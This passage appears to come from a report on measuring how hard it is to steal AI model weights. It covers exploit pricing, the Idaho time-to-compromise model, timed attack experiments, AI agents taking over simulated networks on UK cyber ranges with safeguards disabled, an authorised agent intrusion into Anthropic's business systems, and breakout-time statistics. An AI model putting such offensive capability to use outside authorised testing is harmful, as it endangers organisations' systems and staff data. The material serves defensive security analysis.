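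They also hide how thieves spread their costs. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith consider a thief who uses an unreported flaw in common software to rob one victim after another, until someone notices how it works and the vendor fixes it. If all the victims are alike, the exploit is worth:

*value = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) ÷ chance that a theft exposes the flaw*

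Suppose each victim holds $50,000, 80% of attacks succeed, and 1% end in a conviction that the thief would pay $1 million to avoid. Each attack is then worth $30,000 to the thief on average. If each attack has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to carry out 20, and the exploit is worth $600,000. A thief could therefore profit from spending $500,000 to find a new flaw, even though each victim holds only $50,000. If victims doubled the chance of exposing the flaw to 10%, the exploit's value would halve to $300,000, which is less than the cost of finding it.

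Schechter and Smith treat insiders and competitors separately because these attackers usually have one target in mind. Competitors may look for mistakes in how the target has set up and connected its systems, since they don't need an attack that works on other targets. Someone trying to steal one developer's model weights is in a similar position. The developer can compare the cost of the theft with the value of the weights more directly, but it can learn little about its own configuration from the price of an iPhone exploit.

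### The Idaho time-to-compromise model

A price does not measure how long an attack would take. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory needed to estimate how much a set of improvements had strengthened an industrial control system. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), they defined time-to-compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component. They estimated its expected value from the number of known flaws in the component and the attacker's skill.

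They divided an attacker's work into three processes:

1. The attacker has a ready-made exploit for one of the component's known flaws, and only has to adapt it and run it.
2. The component has known flaws, but the attacker has no exploit for them and must find or write one.
3. The attacker can use none of the known flaws, and has to discover a new one or wait for someone else to do so.

The chance of having a ready-made exploit is:

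*P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/k)*

Here *v* is the number of known flaws in the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the number of known flaws in all software, which was 9,447 in the database the researchers used. They assume that exploits are spread evenly over those flaws, so each exploit has a *v/k* chance of fitting the component, and on average *vm/k* of the attacker's exploits fit. The exponential term is approximately the chance that none fit.

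| Attacker | Ready-made exploits (*m*) | Share of known flaws the attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% |
| Expert | 450 | 100% |

The novice's 50 exploits come from Metasploit, a website that offered that many in an easy-to-use form. McQueen and colleagues chose the other values of *m* by assuming that the number of exploits grows roughly exponentially with skill. The shares in the last column come from one expert on the team, who looked at 20 flaws and judged that a novice could exploit three, a beginner six, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20.

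Each process also needs an average time. For an attacker with a ready-made exploit, it is one working day, a figure the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily", based partly on an intrusion experiment with student attackers. Writing an exploit takes 5.8 days per attempt, which was then the average time between a flaw's announcement and the appearance of exploit code. The attacker tries known flaws in random order until one works. An expert succeeds at the first attempt, while a beginner who can exploit three of ten known flaws needs 2.75 attempts on average, or about 16 days.

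An attacker who needs a new flaw waits for:

*t₃ = (1/share − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days*

New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average, and a beginner can use only about one in three of them. The model subtracts half an interval from the expected wait because the attacker usually arrives partway through one, then adds 5.8 days for writing the exploit. This gives 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice.

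The expected time-to-compromise is a weighted sum of the three:

*T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)*

The times *t₁*, *t₂* and *t₃* correspond to the three processes in the order listed above. The chance that the attacker can use none of the known flaws is *u*, which equals (1 − share)^*v* for a component with *v* flaws.

For an expert, *u* is zero whenever there is a known flaw, so the last term disappears and *t₂* is 5.8 days. If the component has ten known flaws, *vm/k* is 10 × 450 ÷ 9,447, or 0.476, and the chance of having a ready-made exploit is 38%. The expected time is 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 5.8, or about 4.0 days. Fixing five of the flaws lowers the chance to 21% and raises the expected time to about 4.8 days, an increase of only 20%.

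For a beginner facing the same ten flaws, the average time to compromise is about 15.6 days. Using ready-made exploits contributes 0.1 days, writing new ones 13.2 and waiting for new flaws 2.2.

Fixing the last known flaw has a much larger effect than fixing earlier ones. An expert needs 5.6 days to compromise the system if one known flaw remains and 21 days if none does. As long as at least one remains, the expert's average stays between 1 and 5.8 days.

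### The control system and its weakest machine

McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a small system that controls field equipment. A scanning program found 154 serious flaws before the improvements and 21 afterwards, a reduction of 86%. But the most vulnerable machine, which an attacker would choose, went only from 19 flaws to 11.

| Attacker | Days with 19 flaws | Days with 11 flaws | Increase | Days with no known flaws |
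|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 43% | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 15% | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 17% | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 31% | 21.0 |

The reported increase in time-to-compromise is 13% to 30%, but the increase calculated from the reported days is 15% to 43%. The published percentages seem to come from dividing the extra days by the new time instead of the old one. Either way, time-to-compromise grew far less than the 86% fall in vulnerabilities might suggest.

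Breaking into one machine is only part of an attack. In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues added up the times along each route through the system and took the shortest total. They estimated that an expert who wants to control the field equipment would spend one day on reconnaissance, 2.9 days breaking into the weakest machine and two days working out how to issue the commands, or 5.9 days in total. The security improvements raise the total to 6.8 days.

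To turn time into risk, the researchers assume that the chance of a successful attack is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so doubling the time halves the risk. Under this assumption, the improvements reduced the risk of someone taking over the equipment by 2.6% to 13.9%, depending on the attacker's skill. The reduction is smallest for beginners, who would need an estimated 60 days to learn to issue the commands, so two extra days at the weakest machine make little difference. The researchers justify the assumption only by its simplicity and the plausible idea that slower attacks succeed less often.

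These times cannot go straight into a timeline like the one for Oak Ridge, because an expert would spend most of the 2.9 days preparing exploits before touching the target.

McQueen and colleagues also considered assuming that any known vulnerability is enough to let an attacker in, so fixing some gives no protection while others remain. They rejected this assumption as too pessimistic for general use but saw some merit in it for a highly skilled attacker determined to compromise a particular site. A state that wants a developer's model weights fits that description.

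### Later versions

Leversage and Byres developed the approach for whole networks in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008). They modelled an attack as a series of states and estimated the time an intruder spends in each, which gives a time-to-compromise interval for each level of attacker skill.

*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) identifies several mathematical and methodological faults in the original metric. The beginner's case above shows one inconsistency. The number of attempts is calculated as if exactly three of the ten flaws are usable, so the beginner must eventually succeed, but the formula for *u* allows a 2.8% chance that none is. The attacker's skill is still an assumption in the revised metric, beta-TTC, but a continuous scale replaces the four skill levels and follows a beta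 distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Beta-TTC also accounts for how hard each flaw is to exploit, so ten difficult flaws no longer count the same as ten easy ones.

### Assumed inputs and missing tests

McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated their numbers of ready-made exploits or their distributions of attack times. They called their assumption that exploits are evenly spread "incorrect", since attackers are more likely to have exploits for common software. They also treated break-ins on different machines as independent, even where the machines share a flaw.

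The sample of 20 flaws alone leaves a lot of room for error. If a novice can exploit three of the 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so a novice's waiting time for a new flaw could be between about 70 and 940 days, rather than the estimated 193. The formula also makes a system look safer when the catalogue of flaws in other software grows. If *k* doubled while *m* stayed the same, the expert's time against ten flaws would rise from 4.0 to 4.8 days without any change to the component.

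Comparisons between two versions of a system are somewhat more reliable than the estimated number of days, because errors in the inputs affect both versions, but the comparisons still depend on those inputs. Cutting the number of flaws from ten to five would add 40% to the time if an expert had 900 ready-made exploits instead of 450, and 10% if the expert had 225. The model can still support the advice to look at the weakest machine rather than the total number of flaws, because that advice does not depend on the exact value of *m*. However, an owner cannot use the model to judge whether a particular round of fixes is worth its price.

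Lack of testing is common in the field. Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), the survey of 90 models that Kunz and colleagues cite, covered work published between 1981 and 2008 and found that researchers had seldom compared their methods with data from real systems. It also found that many of their assumptions came from other fields without good evidence that they held for security. For example, the Idaho model calculates the waiting time for new flaws with the constant-rate formula that engineers use for equipment failures. An earlier study of operating systems gave McQueen and colleagues some support for this choice because it could not reject a constant rate of discovery, but failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true.

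In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security writer Adam Shostack thought that Verendel had set too high a standard. He compared security to health, which nobody can represent correctly with a number, though doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. A measure, he argued, can help people improve without being exactly right. One commenter pointed out that Verendel was criticising attempts to quantify security as a whole, not rejecting measurement in principle. Another, who had heard Verendel present the work, replied that a field advances when researchers keep asking what experiment would prove them wrong, and that quantified security would "meander forever" without such an experiment.

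Shostack's comparison with blood pressure justifies narrow measures, such as the time one kind of attack takes. But doctors trust blood pressure because they have followed patients and seen who fell ill, and nobody has done an equivalent study for time-to-compromise.

In principle, an experiment could test the Idaho model. A researcher could give experts two versions of a component, one with ten known flaws and one with five, and see whether they take the predicted averages of 4.0 and 4.8 days. Individual times should vary widely, and with the spread that McQueen and colleagues assume, the researcher would need about 400 attacks on each version to detect the difference reliably. Testing the effect of removing the last known flaw would take far fewer attacks, since the predicted increase, from 5.6 to 21 days, is much larger.

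### What an attack costs a state

RAND has a different objection, which applies even to perfectly measured cost figures. A state's marginal cost for one more operation is far below the full cost of building the capability. Suppose an intelligence service has spent $500 million on staff, exploits and access to communications networks. If stealing one developer's weights then takes another $2 million, a developer that advertises a $500 million cost to break has overstated the obstacle by a factor of 250. Weis's idle GPUs created the same gap between marginal and full cost on a smaller scale.

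The full cost still matters because it limits how many organisations can attempt the theft. A criminal group without the $500 million cannot carry out the operation for $2 million unless someone sells it the tools. The marginal cost matters for the few organisations that already have the tools. A single cost to break cannot represent both costs. Schechter's definition takes the lowest cost for anyone, so it would give the state's $2 million.

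Using an existing exploit also has a cost, because each use may reveal it. If an exploit would be worth $5 million in future operations, and an attack on a well-monitored developer has a 20% chance of exposing it, that attack has an expected cost of $1 million to the attacker. Better detection by the developer raises this cost even when it comes too late to stop the theft. But the cost can't exceed the exploit's full future value, so a state that values the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars would still go ahead.

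## Timed attacks by people and by AI agents

Testing the Idaho model's predictions would require timing people as they attack a real system. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed such experiments in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, twelve years before the model appeared. They were dissatisfied with the Orange Book, an American defence standard that graded computer systems by their safeguards. A higher grade might well mean a more secure system, but the grade did not show how well it would resist an attack. Reliability engineers could already say how often a machine failed in use, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security, with breaches in place of failures.

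### Effort to the next breach

Reliability engineers usually measure failures against running time. This works badly for deliberate attacks, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring breaches against the attacker's effort instead, which could include money, hours and experience. Effort covers preparation on the attacker's own machines. It also covers bribery, since a bribe takes no time to offer but a larger one is more likely to work.

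They defined a security function:

*R(e) = P(E > e)*

Here *E* is the effort the next breach will take, and *R(e)* is the chance that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent effort *e*. If *R*(100 hours) is 0.7, an attacker willing to spend 100 hours has a 30% chance of getting in. The function measures only strength. Littlewood and colleagues set aside exposure, which here means how much effort attackers spend over time.

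They acknowledged many unknowns, including whether an attacker's chance of success per hour rises or falls. It should fall if attackers try their best ideas first, and rise if they learn from their failures. If the two effects cancel out, the chance stays constant and *E* follows an exponential distribution, so its average is enough to describe the system's strength.

Littlewood and colleagues also did not know how to add up the efforts of different attackers. In the simplest model, a thousand people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. They doubted this. If they were right, a developer that has repelled thousands of amateurs has learned little about how it would fare against one team that works for a year.

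Attackers also invent methods that nobody has listed, and owners miss some breaches, so attackers and owners will estimate different odds of a successful attack on the same system. A failed attack can still be useful. Someone who has tried 900 of 1,000 possible passwords without success needs about 50 more guesses on average, compared with 500 at the start, and could sell the list of failed passwords to another attacker.

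Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether *R(e)* ever reaches zero. If it levels off at 5%, even an attacker with unlimited resources will fail one time in 20. A developer would like to claim this about a state attacker, but no experiment with a finite budget could establish it.

They suggested inviting "tame" attackers to break into a designated system, recording what the attackers did, and interviewing them. They advised starting with systems that needed only modest security, because researchers would see too few breaches of more secure systems.

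### Experiments with people

Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden ran such experiments with undergraduates, who attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded data on their activities. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used the results to divide an attack into three phases:

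1. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding out about the system. They seldom succeed, and *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion article, puts any breach at this stage down to luck.
2. In the standard phase, they try known methods, and their chance of success is much higher.
3. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

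Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. If the average were four hours, an attacker would have a 22% chance of a breach in the next hour, whether they had just started or had already spent ten hours without success. This suggests that reliability methods could work for security, at least while attackers are using familiar techniques.

The average time to breach in the standard phase is much less useful for estimating what a state could do. The phases are a hypothesis that Jonsson and Olovsson drew from watching students, and the regular pattern appears only in the middle phase, the standard one. A well-resourced team that wants a developer's model weights can spend months in the innovative phase, and the standard-phase average does not predict how long that team would need.

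Timed attacks can also show how much security a particular control adds. In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants try to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) used one at Oxford to study security controls, because organisations and insurers need to know how much risk remains once the controls are in place. An experimenter can add or remove one control and keep everything else the same, which avoids the confounding that affects studies of real firms.

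Finding enough attackers is difficult. If times to breach are exponentially distributed, a researcher needs about 33 breaches with the security control and 33 without it to reliably detect a doubling of the average time. Someone who has broken in once already knows how, so the experiment needs about 66 skilled people who have never seen the system.

### AI agents on simulated networks

Using an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, removes much of this difficulty. Researchers can restart it with no memory of the last attempt and run it as often as they can afford. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks.

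The AI Security Institute's range called The Last Ones represents a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimated in April 2026 that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. An earlier estimate was 14 hours. Cooling Tower, a seven-step range, represents an industrial control system. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted attack route.

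| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
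| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Zero Energy results come from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's total leaves out a twelfth run that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped.

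Counting completed steps as well as full successes captures some of the partial progress that Littlewood and colleagues described. Opus 4.6 never took over the network but completed 16 steps on average, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the later version of Mythos Preview may owe part of its lead to chance. The change on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance, since 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least about 74%.

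Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and that the institute had expected it to withstand attack for some time. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the earlier ranges did. It was still easier to attack than a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public could not expect the same results from the released versions.

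### What an attempt costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, the 66 runs needed to test a control would cost $3,300. Most runs probably cost more, but a laboratory could still afford them far more easily than 66 human experts. However, 66 runs of one model are less varied than 66 people, because they share the same knowledge and blind spots. The experiment would measure precisely how much the control hinders that model, but a different attacker might bypass it easily.

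The cost of the fastest run also understates what an attacker should expect to pay for a success, since failed attempts cost money too. Suppose a tester gives an agent ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Three attempts succeed after 60 million tokens each, and the other seven use their whole budget. The total is 880 million tokens, or about 293 million per success, which is almost five times the 60 million used in each successful run.

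The AI Security Institute set frontier models to look for weaknesses in a real system. It reported that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and that the whole project, which compared several models, used less than £1,000. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find the route.

These are marginal costs, which leave out training the model and whatever an attacker would have to do to get a copy without safeguards.

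Agents also change how much human skill an attack needs. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI help did not do significantly better at offensive tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human participants and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made these capabilities much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise. An effort measure that counts only the attacker's own hours and training will therefore leave out a growing share of the effort.

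### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

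Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

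The 12 hours may understate the total effort. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's account. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

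Unlike Zero Energy, this was a working company with staff and monitoring, so the intrusion gives a more realistic estimate of the effort needed to reach a developer's business systems. It does not show how much effort it would take to reach the weights. The agents did not reach them, but this is only weak evidence that a thief would fail, because researchers who work under a company's rules have to stop where a thief would carry on.

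### Upper limits and comparisons

A successful test sets an upper limit on the cost of an attack, as the sale of an exploit does. If an agent breaks into a network for $50, anyone who has the agent can break into that network for $50 or less, as long as it is set up the same way.

A failed test, like an unclaimed reward, sets no reliable lower limit on a system's security, because a stronger attacker may still get in easily, and even the same agent might succeed with more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by a roughly similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that stalls at 100 million tokens may therefore get further with a billion. An intelligence service could pay for the extra computing and also use its own experts, undisclosed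 flaws and bribes, which the agent lacked.

Comparisons between defences are more useful, provided the attacker is neither too weak nor too strong for them. GPT-5.6 Sol already fails every time against Zero Energy, so testers could not use it to judge whether a new control improves the defence. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds every time, so they would have to measure whether the control makes its attacks slower or more expensive. The ranking of defences may also depend on the attacker. A control that delays a novice by a week might delay an expert by only a few minutes, so a developer worried about experts should not choose controls by how well they stop novices.

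### Why a cost needs a date

If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it would have recorded no successful attack. OpenAI's next generation of models succeeded against the same network defences for as little as $50 an attack.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models, which would multiply it almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated that the length was doubling every eight months.

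Models soon improved faster than even the faster estimate predicted. At the estimated pace, they would need about 23 months to progress from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and the institute timed human experts on only some of its tasks and estimated the rest. But an error of a few hours in those estimates would not change the conclusion that a year-old cost figure may be badly out of date.

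fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design of Zero Energy, now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The $50 figure also depends on the model, the missing security team, the disabled safeguards and the choice of the fastest run, so a date alone is not enough to interpret it.

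The effort needed for an attack falls sooner for some attackers than for others. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warns that open models may not match the latest improvements after the same delay. If they do, attackers who cannot get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could have an equally capable model by about the middle of 2027.

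## Dwell time, breakout time and detection latency in incident records

Testers know exactly when an attack on a practice network begins because they start it, but when a company discovers a real intruder, somebody has to work out when that intruder arrived. Companies often hire a specialist firm to do this, and several of these firms publish yearly statistics from their cases. These statistics are the main public evidence of how quickly real attackers move and how long they go unnoticed.

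Dwell time, the best-known figure, is the number of days from when an intruder gets in to when the intrusion is detected. Breakout time covers a much shorter part of the attack, from first access to the intruder's move to a second machine. Detection latency is more general because it can be measured from any action the attacker takes. A company might need 100 days to notice that someone is using a stolen password, but only ten minutes to notice the same person copying a database.

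### How investigators arrive at the numbers

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, covers the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025. The security company Sophos explains its selection in more detail in *Nowhere, man* (2026), which uses 661 cases from the year to October 2025. Its analysts recorded each case under 52 headings, reconstructed its timeline, and excluded cases that they could not clarify or that might identify a client. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases.

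CrowdStrike, which sells security software and tracks attackers across its clients' networks, publishes breakout times. *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) explains that the company's averages for each type of attacker covered only intrusions where CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another machine and could tell who was responsible. The averages therefore left out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine and those whose move nobody saw.

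Investigators date the start of an intrusion by the earliest trace of the attacker, such as a login or a new file, but that trace often no longer exists. Sophos found that some firewalls keep their logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Some intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files. If the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, an investigator can record a dwell time of 90 days or leave the case out, and either choice makes intrusions look shorter than they were.

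Mandiant and Sophos publish medians, while CrowdStrike publishes means, which a few very slow cases can raise well above the median. If five intruders break out after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100 minutes, the median is 15 minutes but the mean is 30, and four of the five are faster than the mean. A defender who plans around CrowdStrike's figure is therefore probably planning for an intruder who is slower than the typical one.

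### Dwell time since 2011

Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities and so receive their access from the employer.

Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outside organisations alerted them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, median dwell time was about nine days when companies found the intruder themselves and 25 days when they heard from outside, up from 11 days in 2024. However, Google Cloud gave the 2024 medians as 26 days when an outside organisation raised the alarm and five when the attacker did. The 11-day median would fit both groups combined, so the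 increase may come largely from how many ransom notes each year's figure includes.

The longer series shows a steep fall followed by a small rise:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median days** | 205 | 146 | 99 | 101 | 78 | 56 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Mandiant's first report, in 2011, gave a dwell time of 416 days, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) starts its comparison in 2015, when the figure was 146 days, so the fall to 14 days is about 90%. The yearly figures are not strictly comparable because the one for 2021 covers 15 months, as Google Cloud notes.

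Sophos reports much shorter dwell times. Its median was three days in 2025, with five days for clients who called for help after an attack and two for clients whose networks it already monitored. Sophos calls the three days a decrease, but a year earlier Sophos (2025) had reported a median of two days, down from four. It attributed that earlier fall largely to adding monitored clients to the data.

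### Hand-offs and breakouts

Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and pass their access to another group, which might then install ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Mandiant found that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the hand-off is automatic.

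The 22-second figure measures when the second group *could* start work. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, so the figure does not measure the speed of most intrusions.

CrowdStrike (2026) put the mean breakout time for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a mean of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began exfiltrating data within four minutes of getting in.

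Its earlier figures covered all attackers, including states, so they do not form one series with the recent ones:

| Year | Mean, all attackers | Mean, criminals only |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | |
| 2018 | about 4 h 30 min | over 9 h |
| 2019 | 9 h | |
| 2021, to August | 2 h 30 min | about 1 h 30 min |
| 2024 | | about 48 min |
| 2025 | | 29 min |

The overall mean breakout time more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2019. In *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), CrowdStrike attributed most of the rise to an influx of less skilled criminals. Russian state groups averaged just under 19 minutes in 2018, but a defender who watched only the overall mean would have concluded that attackers were getting slower. Criminals' breakout time has since fallen, from over nine hours in 2018 to 29 minutes in 2025.

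Breakout time also depends on the victim's defenses. CrowdStrike acknowledges that an attacker who picks badly defended networks will move faster, although it expects such differences to average out across many clients.

### Response targets

CrowdStrike based a target, the 1-10-60 rule, on breakout time. Under the rule, defenders should detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove the intruder within 60. The aim is to finish before the intruder reaches a second machine, while cleaning up is still fairly easy. The rule applies a principle from physical security, that delay must exceed detection time plus response time, with breakout time as the delay.

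On average, a team that met the rule had almost an hour to spare when CrowdStrike first measured breakout time, but would be half an hour late against criminals in 2025.

Averages hide how often the defenders would win. Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an intruder is still on the first machine after *t* minutes is then:

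*P(no breakout by t) = exp(−t / mean breakout time)*

With the 2017 mean breakout time of 118 minutes, a team that always took 60 minutes would have finished in time in 60% of intrusions. With a mean of 29 minutes, it would finish in time in 13%. To reach 90%, it would have to finish in about three minutes, which leaves little time for a person to look at anything. The true distribution may have a different shape, but an hour would be too slow under any plausible one.

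Few companies came near an hour. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* reports that companies in a 2019 CrowdStrike survey said they needed an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident. CrowdStrike reports that the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up, called the speed of detection and response a useful indicator of how mature a company's security operations are. Some insurers were experimenting with the rule.

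### AI agents and the end of breakout time

AI played a small part in the recorded intrusions behind the 2025 averages. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload. The investigators' accounts had changed by the autumn of 2026.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike investigation of an attacker who compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. One AI agent chose tasks and another carried them out. At one victim, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts.

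Other firms report similar speeds. Microsoft has warned that AI cuts the time attackers need for their work after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes full intrusions that take minutes, with 26 cases tracked in 30 days. Unit 42, another investigation team, studied a slower intrusion, in which agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under ten hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this would previously have taken weeks.

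Columbus writes that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time and that nobody agrees on a replacement. One of six candidates is the time a defender takes to revoke an agent's access. CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report of August 2026 already led with how soon attackers exploit a newly published flaw.

CrowdStrike's October report describes four attackers who used agents. CrowdStrike could study them because all four had left their tools in openly accessible folders. More careful attackers would not have made that mistake, so these cases may be a poor guide to how the best-run agents behave.

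### Intruders who are not in a hurry

Viewing an intrusion as a race against the clock fits criminals who need to spread through a network quickly, lock or steal what they can, and demand payment. Even for them, reaching a second machine is only an intermediate step. An intruder who wants one database and lands on the server that holds it can achieve that goal without breaking out to another machine.

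State groups can also be fast, as the Russian figure from 2018 shows, but speed is often not their goal. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that stay on routers and other network devices where ordinary security software cannot run. From there they can copy passwords and other data passing through, so they may never need to move to an ordinary server or workstation. Such a group could have a dwell time of a year without ever having a breakout time.

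The idea of a race between attacker and defender applies even less to the North Korean workers. They have legitimate accounts from their first day, and their dwell time is close to their length of employment. In several of Mandiant's cases, it was more than a year.

For a developer guarding model weights, the 122-day median for the espionage cases that Mandiant dated is more relevant than the 29-minute mean breakout time. A thief who goes unnoticed for 122 days could copy a two-terabyte file at only 1.5 megabits per second. A limit on outbound data that seems strict for a 29-minute breakout may therefore still let a spy take the whole file over several months.

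### Why the median moves

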